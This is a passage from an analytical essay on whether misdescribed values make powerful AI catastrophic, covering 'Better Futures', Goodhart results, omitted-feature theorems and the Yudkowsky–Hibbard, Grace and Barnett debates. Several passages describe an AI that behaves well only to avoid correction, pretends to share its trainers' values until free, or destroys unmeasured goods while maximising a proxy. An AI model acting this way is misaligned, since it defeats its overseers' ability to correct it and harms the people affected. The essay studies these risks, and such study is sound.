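The number of factors also affects how valuable it is to try to improve the future. In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if value depends on a great many factors, people who improve the future will still get many of them wrong. They might raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum to 10⁻⁹, which is a tenfold improvement but still an extreme failure. MacAskill replied that this would be true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five, and that people might do most good where only a few factors matter. The blog essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* uses a model with hundreds of factors to reach the opposite conclusion, that improving the future could be astronomically more important than surviving. Shulman's conclusion fits the gamble scale better, because on that scale going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ is worth no more than an extra one-in-a-billion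 chance of the best feasible future.

The same blog essay calls it a major mistake to limit the factors to values from 0 to 1, because this excludes futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out such futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider them very unlikely or safe to ignore. Allowing negative factors wouldn't be a simple fix, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world with two terrible features could be rated as good.

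### Which moral views are fussy?

The product is only one possible shape for V, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also survey others, sorting them by how the greatest achievable value grows with the available resources. Value might have a ceiling, or it might grow without limit, whether in proportion to resources, faster, or more slowly. They set aside the faster-growth view because it would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside slower growth without a ceiling, which they think shares most of the faults of proportional growth and of views with a ceiling.

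**Unbounded and linear.** Total utilitarianism, on which value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example of proportional growth. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming no one else put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds value separately, so an ideal future finds the best use for a parcel and repeats it. That use might be a planet with a long history or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect almost every other use to be much worse, because value per unit of resources probably follows a fat-tailed distribution, as wealth and city sizes do. They quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor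 Dostoevsky on joys worth years of ordinary life, though they suspect both of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

That is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy. Intensity isn't the same as value, and a gap between the top two experiences in a human life reveals little about minds that nobody has built. They add that even if we are only uncertain whether the tail is fat, we should expect a fat-tailed distribution. That is correct about averages, but the actual tail could still be thin.

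Linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. One way to avoid favouring such gambles is to put a ceiling on value, so that each addition counts for less as the total approaches it. But if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so for human purposes this view is approximately linear too, and just as fussy about which futures count as near-best. This conclusion holds only if those other civilisations exist.

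**A low bound, with goods and bads counted separately.** The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, and be low enough for common-sense utopia to get at least halfway to it. Suppose g is the amount of good and b the amount of bad, both in star systems' worth, and let

V = g/(1 + g) − b/(1 + b).

Common-sense utopia around one star, with nothing bad in it, has g = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.5. If people settle all 10²² stars within reach and everything goes well except around one of them, the goods contribute almost exactly 1, but the bad star subtracts 0.5, leaving the total just short of mostly great. A failure in one part in 10²² therefore removes half the value. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent.

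This view is the survey's strongest case for axiological fragility, at least if one measures closeness by shares of resources. In absolute terms, though, the flaw is enormous, since one bad star contains as much evil as common-sense utopia contains good. The formula also gives odd results when a civilisation grows. A one-star civilisation that devotes 1% of its resources to bad things scores about 0.49. If it spreads to all 10²² stars in the same proportions, both terms approach 1 and its score falls almost to 0. OscarD instead objected that it is hard to know what to count separately. A happy life with some painful days adds nothing to b if the unit is a whole life, but it adds something if the unit is a moment.

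**A low bound, with goods and bads counted together.** The last option is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the bound. If things go badly around a quarter of the stars and well around the rest, the universe still has an immense surplus of good, so it scores close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably "easygoing", meaning that many likely futures come close to the best, but they think it has serious faults. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of joy, for a total of 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would lift the score to 0.5, though the universe would be almost unchanged.

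Any view that applies the ceiling to the difference humanity makes has another problem, because it can rank one option above another that gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of goodness. Bad futures are also a problem. If their badness has a floor, adding vast amounts of suffering to an already terrible world hardly matters. If it has no floor, a small risk of the worst future can make extinction preferable. In one illustration, the worst future scores −10,000, so a one-in-10,000 chance of it would cancel out a near-certainty of the best.

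### Rare futures and steep values

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. This doesn't establish that V is steep, because fussiness depends on both the shape of V and how likely each future is. On a linear view, losing 1% of the galaxies loses 1% of the value, so V slopes gently. The view is still fussy because most likely futures use too few galaxies or use them in the wrong way, and a shortfall of billions of galaxies is a large change.

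Fussiness takes no account of which futures resemble each other. Suppose that 1,000 of a million equally likely futures are mostly great. V is equally fussy whether those 1,000 form a cluster of similar worlds, so that a small mistake leads from one great future to another, or are scattered at random among the rest, so that almost any change to one of them is ruinous. Axiological fragility is true in the scattered case, but false for most of the cluster in the other. The evidence about fat tails suggests how rare the best uses of resources are, but not how quickly value falls as one moves away from them.

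| View | Are mostly-great futures rare? | Where does V change sharply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Yes: nearly all resources must go to nearly the best use | Not with the amount of resources; perhaps with small changes in their use |
| Bounded over the whole universe | Yes, for the same reason | As for the linear view |
| Low bound, goods and bads separate | Yes: one bad part in 10²² is too much | Near the best futures, as soon as a trace of bad appears |
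| Low bound, goods and bads together | Probably not | Where goods and bads almost cancel out |

The table shows that fussiness and steepness are different. The only easygoing view has a cliff, where a single star can make the difference between 0 and 0.5, while the linear view is fussy but has no cliff at any amount of resources.

Fussiness depends on which futures are likely, so doubts about forecasting apply to it too. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can know in advance what people will later discover. On this objection, any ranking of futures rests on large assumptions about what people will learn and come to value. MacAskill himself thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. The objection weakens claims about which futures are likely more than it weakens claims about the shape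 of V. One can use the formula above to calculate the effect of a single bad star without predicting whether there will be one.

A future with a low score isn't necessarily bleak. In the 2026 discussion thread, Moorhouse warned that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make one that scores 0.00001 sound barren. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would still be real, and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. A total utilitarian can believe that common-sense utopia misses nearly all achievable value and still think it wonderful. This is very different from Yudkowsky's claim that losing a single value could leave a future with almost nothing of worth.

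### Views on which many futures are good enough

The case for an easygoing V starts from the intuition that Moorhouse and MacAskill share and then reject. If a guarantee of common-sense utopia is better than a 50% chance of the best feasible future, then by their own definition common-sense utopia is mostly great. One of their objections to the joint view is that it seems strange for one star to tip the scales. But it also seems strange to prefer a 0.001% chance of a vast future to a guaranteed wonderful one, so the linear view is counterintuitive too. Easygoing views may be only a "narrow slice" of the options, but one theory could deserve more confidence than all the others together.

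An easygoing view could also take a different form from the one they criticise. OscarD proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off as numbers grow. Adding one happy star to two million evenly balanced galaxies barely changes the average, so the star no longer makes a decisive difference. MacAskill agreed, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind. He objected that the view would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, that the worth of one region would depend on what happens elsewhere, and that near-term extinction would probably count as very good in expectation. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses, and had said from the start that he leans towards a linear view. The proposal is also easygoing mainly about population size. If future minds could be a thousand times happier than we are, a large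 population of people like us would still score very low.

Some values can be satisfied completely. The "easygoing liberal" whom Moorhouse and MacAskill describe wants people to be able to live as they choose, and doesn't much mind what they choose. If all that matters is that everyone has enough and is free, then a monastery, a city and a fleet of exploring ships might all be perfect. Such a V would also make mistakes in S less dangerous, since perfect states give the protection that Cross and colleagues described. Suppose people rate 1,000 states, using at least three different scores. If 300 of the states are perfect, values must be wrong about at least 301 states to be catastrophic, but if only one is perfect, two errors can be enough. The protection requires states that people rate as exactly perfect, so it doesn't extend to values that level off without reaching their upper limit.

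Some excellent futures might also be impossible to rank against each other. A contemplative civilisation might be neither better nor worse than an adventurous one, nor exactly as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that every pair of futures is comparable under V, which they call a very substantive assumption. Without it, a great variety of futures might be unsurpassed, and the gamble scale couldn't give all of them a number.

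Suffering-focused views fit the scale even less well. If only suffering matters, an empty universe is as good as a painless utopia, so extinction ties with the best feasible future, and a scale that sets one at 0 and the other at 1 makes no sense. On such a view, a huge variety of worlds are equally good, but that doesn't mean we are likely to get one. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thought that astronomical suffering, among digital minds or wild animals in space, was almost the default outcome. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods, which is far from ignoring goods.

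Someone unsure which view is right might try averaging them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to an unbounded view and two bounded ones, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia just qualifies as mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view, and they reject that assumption. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence by a factor of a billion, even though it meant that far more was at stake on that view.

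They prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, and conclude that the fairest compromises are themselves fussy. The choice of method can reverse a decision. They compare a safe option that has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia to a bolder one that has a 70% chance of eutopia but a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaging the scores ranks the bold option far below extinction, while comparing the views in pairs ranks it well above the safe option. Such compromises guide people who don't know what V is, and those people's uncertainty doesn't make V fussy if it is in fact easygoing.

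### What makes V true

This argument doesn't depend on whether value is objective. MacAskill says that *Better Futures* doesn't require moral realism, and that anti-realists can read the "correct" moral view as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This substitution works at each step. The gamble scale needs a ranking of prospects, which could be based on objective facts or on someone's considered preferences. In either case, the formula implies that the bad star subtracts 0.5, and the number of galaxies is an empirical fact. A realist who thinks total happiness is objectively good and a subjectivist who, after ideal reflection, would care only about total happiness should both conclude that an ideal Milky Way is worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future.

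MacAskill adds in a footnote that a reader's sympathy for realism or anti-realism might affect whether they think eutopia is easy to reach. It could do so by affecting how they treat the intuition about common-sense utopia. A realist can dismiss the intuition as a mistake about an independent fact, even if everyone would still have it after unlimited reflection. An idealised subjectivist can't dismiss an intuition that survives such reflection, because if a person who had learned and considered everything relevant would still prefer a guarantee of common-sense utopia to a 50% chance of the best future, then common-sense utopia is mostly great by that person's standard.

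## The case that descriptions of value miss what matters

An agent with an error in its description of V can lose most of the available value if it is powerful enough to reach worlds where the error is large. This can happen even if V itself never drops sharply. People can introduce the error by leaving something out, giving examples that fit more than one interpretation, or not knowing what they value in a situation nobody has faced before.

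### Leaving things out

The philosopher William Frankena listed the things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list, which Arbital quotes, starts with life, consciousness and activity, includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty, and ends with reputation, honour, esteem and "etc." Because the "etc." leaves the list incomplete, a programmer who wanted to turn it into a goal for an AI would have to find out what else belongs on it.

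Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating most of its items as means to a few others. Freedom tends to make people happier, so an agent that valued only happiness and could make only small changes might well protect freedom. But a much more powerful agent can look for other sources of happiness, and would get more happiness from a vast number of brains held at maximum happiness with no freedom at all.

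Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning. Human minds evolved to answer questions such as which snakes are poisonous, but they could later work out general relativity because a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, apply to every factual question. If no such small set of principles covers value, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. A hedonist would object that all value comes down to pleasure.

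Besides omitting things or weighting them wrongly, a formula can capture a concept by the wrong features or measure the right thing over too small an area, as *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes. But as *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) points out, hardly any concept fits into a short definition or a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. People still teach one another what a cat is, mostly by pointing at cats. So the difficulty of writing values down might only be a reason to teach them by example.

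### Learning from smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

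Hibbard thought this absurd. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers*, an exchange on a mailing list, that the machine's behaviour looks foolish only compared with what its programmers intended. The machine doesn't check its code against their intentions and return it for correction. While it is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody has reason to correct it about them. By the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it. Hibbard answered in the same exchange that Yudkowsky was relying on primitive systems that fail trivially and had not demonstrated a general problem.

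Yudkowsky set out the general problem more fully in *Magical Categories*. Suppose an AI's training data label three smiles as positive examples and several frowns, cats and vehicles as negative ones. The AI later encounters a fourth smile and a molecular smiley face. One rule accepts only the smile and another accepts both, but both rules fit every training example. Which one the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others.

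A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting such images into smiles and non-smiles. Each newly labelled image rules out half the remaining rules. A million labels would therefore reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million, leaving it almost unchanged.

The same count applies to cats, though, and machines do learn to recognise cats. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think values are different, and his reason is that where people draw the boundary of a concept depends on their purpose. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Someone choosing what a superintelligence should produce would exclude her smile, because they don't want more painted smiles. An AI that is excellent at finding natural groupings could still draw the boundary in the wrong place for the purpose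 at hand.

Yudkowsky expects that a powerful AI that valued smiles, even with a perfect concept of a smile, would fix somebody's face in a permanent smile and start copying it. In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes. A reader of the essay added that an AI trying to create as many smiles as possible would gain far fewer by pleasing its programmers than it could make later. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to avoid correction, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence about its goal.

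*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) draws on both Frankena's book and Hibbard's proposal. Of the two replies to Hibbard, the one about copying faces is harder to answer, because smiles are the wrong target however well the machine recognises them.

More data does not always help either. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and wants to stay healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

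A common method of learning from people's choices assumes that when they compare two short sequences of events, they consider only how good those events are. In practice, people also think about what will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and the data consist of comparisons between single steps, the machine treats a state's prospects as its immediate worth. This happens even with unlimited data, because the assumption about how people choose is wrong.

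### Ignorance of values

Hibbard's critics assumed that people would recognize a wrong answer. Wei Dai is more worried about what he calls "ignorance of values". He thinks people don't know what their real values are, especially in the unfamiliar situations the future will bring. If he is right, designers can't write those values down and an AI can't learn them by watching people.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was long disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending it would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

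Dai doubts that people's preferences about how to settle such questions are definite enough for an AI to learn. He thinks that working out which kinds of deliberation lead to good results is a huge, unfinished project in philosophy and social science. In a later comment, he says it would take a breakthrough so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it. He adds that people use moral positions partly to compete for status, and that few want to admit it.

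Asking people to judge each new case may not work either. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human judgement to be immune. An AI that sincerely tried to help might present people with situations or arguments that corrupted their values, and then faithfully act on the corrupted values.

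### Why errors grow

None of this shows that the errors cause large losses. Leaving novelty out of the ten goods reduced V by only 5% when V was a sum of square roots. The usual argument for a large loss relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The relevant version is extremal Goodhart, which concerns extreme values of the measure.

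Carlsmith's explanation is roughly that S and V rise and fall together among the worlds people know, but a very powerful agent searches a much larger space, where that correlation can break down. If it does, the fact that a world has the highest S is no evidence about its V, so its expected V is the same as a random world's. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. The argument requires most possible worlds to have little value, but it doesn't require V to be steep, since V could decline gradually from the best world to the worthless ones.

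Carlsmith notes that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give part of that account in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They treat a world's score on S as its true value plus an error, and calculate how the average true value of worlds that score above a threshold m changes as m rises.

Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed, and value has four times the variance of error. For large m, the average true value is then about 0.8m. Error accounts for a fifth of the apparent gain, but true value still rises without limit as m grows. Strong optimisation can therefore still be worthwhile even though the correlation between score and value falls to zero among the highest scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

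Strong optimisation becomes futile if value follows a bell curve but the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from errors, and selecting for even higher scores no longer improves the world. Optimisation becomes harmful if the largest errors also tend to occur where there is little value. In one version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the average value of all worlds is 1, but the average value of those scoring above m shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m², so worlds scoring above 10 have an average value of about 0.01. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does damage.

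Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the value of different uses of resources has a fat tail, which would make great futures rare. These results imply that a fat tail would also make great futures easier to find with a flawed description, provided the errors in S are independent and have thin tails. The worlds that score highest on S would then mostly be the best ones.

### A theorem about omitted goods

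When S leaves something out, its errors depend on V. If the goods compete for resources, an agent that pursues some of them will take resources from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features share resources, and each has a minimum level. The robot keeps increasing its own score until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is none.

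They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources on a feature in its goal, so the state would not be final. The square-root version of the ten goods shows that this need not be a disaster.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal if and only if the feasible worlds above each level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, that means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each extra unit of one feature eventually adds less than the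 person loses elsewhere.

A small example shows how this can happen when V is gentle near its peak. Let x be a website's revenue and y its users' well-being, relative to a balanced level of 0, and suppose that limited resources require x + y ≤ 0. Let

V = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

The best world has x = y = 0, where V is −2. Moving 0.1 units from well-being to revenue lowers V only to −2.01. But a robot that maximises revenue alone will push well-being to its floor. V ends at about −3.1 if that floor is −1, at −148 if it is −5, and at about −22,000 if it is −10.

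Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the goal because these are easier to measure. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. If none of the amounts can go below zero, however, utility falls only to about 14, compared with 20 for the best possible system. The loss can be unlimited only if there is no limit to how low the amounts can go.

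The theorem therefore does not establish how bad an omission would be in practice. That depends on how far the neglected features can fall, and the existence of severe suffering suggests that some can fall far below zero. The theorem also does not cover a goal that includes every feature but weights them slightly wrongly.

### Why hedonism does not help

The argument applies even to a hedonist, who values only pleasure, because the features in the theorem could all be sources of pleasure. Suppose S counts the pleasure of humans but omits that of farm animals, which compete with humans for land. The animals' pleasure can then fall to its minimum, intense suffering, which reduces total pleasure but is not counted in S.

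The description of pleasure could also be wrong. Carlsmith asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting, on reflection, into groups with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, "hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc". If only one kind of matter feels anything, a universe full of another kind would contain no pleasure. A commenter on Arbital made a similar point about a goal that sounds even simpler, arguing that if every human were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still be far from ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of diamond.

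Confusing means with ends can ruin a hedonist's plans too. Marklund and colleagues use a model with three states, which we can picture as ordinary life, an unpleasant flight and a wonderful holiday. Ordinary life is worth 0 per step, the flight −1 and the holiday 20. The flight and the holiday each last one step, and ordinary life lasts 100 steps on average between holidays. A cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields 19 units of pleasure, or about 0.19 per step.

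Suppose S is right about ordinary life and holidays but rates the flight at +1, because people willingly board planes to go on holiday. By this measure the full cycle yields 21 units in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying on the plane yields 1 per step. An agent that maximises S will keep the passenger in the air forever, at a true average of −1 per step, the worst result possible in the model. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion between means and ends leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and rare enough. They have not proved this for more complex environments, though they expect the problem to arise there too.

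### How hard the agent pursues S

In all these examples, the loss depends on how far the agent pursues its goal. Suppose the website starts with low revenue and very contented users, at x = −2 and y = 2, where V is about −7.5. As the robot raises revenue, V rises until it reaches the best world at x = 0. V then declines, but it stays above its starting level until x = 2. If the robot stopped before then, it would have done some good despite having the same defective goal.

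Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this dependence in general terms. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels of performance. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will avoid catastrophe only if its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

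A simple counting argument illustrates this result. Suppose that any goal chosen without knowledge of V has at most probability p of leading the agent to an acceptable world. A message of k bits can pick out at most 2^k goals, so it can't raise the chance above 2^k × p. If p is 2^(−1000), even a well-chosen message of 990 bits leaves the chance of success below one in 1,000. A weaker agent can reach fewer strange worlds, so p is larger and a shorter message can suffice. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

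The result depends on the assumption that capable pursuit of almost any goal ends badly. It covers only fixed goals about outcomes, so it doesn't apply to training an AI to imitate what people do. Modern training sets also contain an enormous number of bits, so whether the requirement can be met depends on how many of those bits are about V.

Uncertainty about S can also reduce the loss. Suppose the website's robot gives a 99% probability to the hypothesis that only revenue matters and 1% to the hypothesis that V is correct. It then maximises −e^(−x) − 0.01e^(−y) and stops at x ≈ 2.3. V ends at about −10, compared with −22,000 for a robot that is certain that only revenue matters and can push well-being down to −10. A spread of probabilities over descriptions could fairly be called a better description itself, but it is much easier to write down than the correct one. It helps only if somebody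 has thought that well-being might matter, because a hypothesis with zero probability has no effect on what the robot does.

The last remedy is to let people change the goal as the robot works, but this doesn't help with every robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, a robot could destroy a great deal of something outside its goal for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. They therefore consider robots that don't waste resources. If the person always puts the features that currently matter most into the goal, and the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement until too many features matter equally.

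A stronger result holds for a robot that can keep everything outside its goal constant. At each update, the person names two features: the one where an extra unit of resources would do the most good, and the one where it would do the least. The robot shifts resources between them, and the process converges on the best feasible world, even though the robot's goal never includes more than two of the things the person cares about. The result also requires that the robot not interfere with the updates, which is why Arbital recommends that an agent accept attempts to correct it.

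Here the person gradually supplies the information that S lacks. Correction can make up for a short list or an ambiguous set of examples, as long as people can tell which feature needs attention next. It helps less with the ignorance that worries Dai. If people can't tell whether a new kind of digital mind is suffering, they won't know whether to add its welfare to the goal.

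## The case that learned descriptions are good enough

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people who write down human values from memory may forget boredom in the same way that a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. Machine-learning systems learn from large numbers of examples and make different kinds of mistakes. Grace points to a website of computer-generated portraits, almost none of which has an obvious flaw, let alone a missing nose. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but she expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

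If a system learned human values as well as these systems learn faces, its S would include boredom and consciousness but give them slightly wrong weights. Yudkowsky's cases show that setting one component of value to zero destroys the value, and Grace finds it strange to call this fragility. As the example of the product of ten goods showed, a wrong weight can reduce value far less than an omission does.

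Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's values and those of the people who trained it. She argues that d doesn't have to be zero. Two people might still disagree after unlimited reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a point, and an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than having some other person decide the future. She allows that this could still be a huge loss for someone who thinks their own ideal future is vastly better than other people's. She expects d to be small, since people also learn their values partly from examples, and more data makes d smaller. She also can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic. A slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much concern for satisfaction compared with joy, doesn't sound to her like the end of everything worthwhile.

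How reassuring this is depends on what d measures. More data leads to fewer mistakes on familiar cases, but on the railway with twenty switches, a single misrated configuration was enough to cause a disaster.

Grace mentions one exception, that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to pursue its own. Such a system's good behaviour during training would put no limit on d.

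In an earlier essay, Grace also objected that the usual illustrations assume a sudden takeover by an AI whose values never change afterwards. If AI systems spread gradually, people can keep modifying and replacing them. Many companies and political movements already have aims that differ from the common good, and laws, social pressures and campaigns pull them back. The outcome would then depend on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Grace regards this as an empirical question and had seen little analysis of it when she wrote the essay.

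### Learning what counts as similar

Commenters on the earlier essay disagreed about how much learning helps. Wentworth had argued that nobody knows which measure of distance between descriptions is relevant. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at finding such measures. He said that any simple mathematical rule for recognising pictures or speech would be fragile, yet trained systems recognise both well.

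Slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers, which Shah attributes to the training data. A system that has only seen labelled photographs can learn patterns that predict the labels without matching the objects people care about. If it could also touch and hear things, and see what happened when it acted on them, he would expect its concepts to be much closer to ours. He does not claim to know what an equally rich set of data about values would contain.

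Wentworth answered that a system can be excellent at guessing the hidden pixels in an image and still group things in ways that no person would. He accepted that a system with rich enough training would probably have roughly the human concept of a tree. He didn't expect the same for values, because people can't say precisely what values are and so couldn't check whether a system had learned the right ones. He said that an engineer building the largest bridge in the world would run simulations first rather than rely on the record of smaller bridges with the same design.

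Shah replied that he was making a prediction, not offering a guarantee. Wentworth's objection is a reason not to rely entirely on a learned S, but an S that nobody can verify may still be a good one. Checking an S is hardest where people don't know their own values, which Dai fears is often the case.

Shah conceded that things would be reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze what a system had learned about values and then made the system far more capable. But he expects systems to keep learning about values as they improve.

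### The most facelike image

Soares was not impressed by the portraits and said he would take notice when the image a system rates as most facelike looks human. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns.

The disagreement is partly about whether an agent with values is more like an image generator or a classifier. A generator turns random numbers into images like its training photographs, while a classifier scores any image it receives. One defender of Grace's analogy produced the most typical output of a face generator, and it was an ordinary face. But an agent that compares plans by their scores uses something like a classifier, and it will choose the highest-scoring plan, however unusual it is. Similarly, writing an excellent essay requires knowing what makes an essay good,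 which is different from knowing what a typical essay looks like.

A system can also combine the two. Let p(x) be how typical an image x is, and let c(x) be a classifier's confidence that it shows a face. The system could look for the image that maximises

log p(x) + w log c(x),

where w controls how much the classifier counts. Suppose c is 0.9 for an ordinary portrait and 0.99 for some pattern of noise, but the noise is a trillion times less typical. The portrait wins until w reaches about 290, after which the noise does.

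An AI that stayed close to plans people might make could therefore use an imperfect S fairly safely. But it would also avoid good plans that were unusual, and one critic expects most good futures to look strange to us now. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that great futures are rare, an AI that kept to typical plans would probably miss them, though the result could still be far better than the empty futures Yudkowsky feared.

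Another commenter doubted that agents maximise their own concepts. For example, people don't most want to befriend whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of a potential friend. This point is about how minds choose, so if it is right, an imperfect S would be safer but no more accurate.

Errors in portraits also do less harm than errors in plans, and people notice them more easily. If one portrait in a million is grotesque, nobody suffers and the developers can fix the problem, but one disastrous plan in a million might leave nobody able to fix it. Anyone can see whether a picture looks like a face, whereas a bad plan can look good to everyone who reviews it.

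### Stating values and being moved by them

Language models let people discuss learned values without the analogy. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) uses the term "value identification problem" for the problem of finding an explicit function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as well as an ordinary person can. He argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was probably on the way to solving it. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually followed instructions as people meant them.

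Barnett's argument depends on the model giving its verdicts openly. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, which would make its understanding useless as an S. But if people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer, they could in principle use its answers to score outcomes for another machine.

Barnett contrasts this with older stories about machines that take instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but doesn't say that she should arrive unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room while filling a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. A year after his essay, Barnett wrote that language models don't usually fail in this way. He concludes only that the complexity of human values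 means people need to have an AI learn them instead of writing them out by hand.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to *prefer* what people value, and that the complexity of those values matters because developers have to get more into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because it might contribute to a solution but doesn't address the main obstacle.

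Barnett had already said that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about human values. His historical claim was that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected difficulty both in specifying a human value function and in getting an AI to care about it, and that specifying it had turned out easier than they thought. *Magical Categories* gives this claim some support, because Yudkowsky described the real problem there as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good". Yudkowsky's defenders read the same passage as a worry about which goal an AI ends up with after training on a limited set of examples.

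Whoever is right about the history, Yudkowsky's reply concerns a different problem from specification fragility. A longer rulebook wouldn't help a doctor who can recite every rule of good practice but sells patients operations they don't need. If a model can describe V accurately but acts on some other goal, the loss doesn't come from anything missing in its description. Even if we call that other goal the model's real S, and a very bad one, its badness would be evidence about how training shapes an agent's motives, and V might still be easy to describe.

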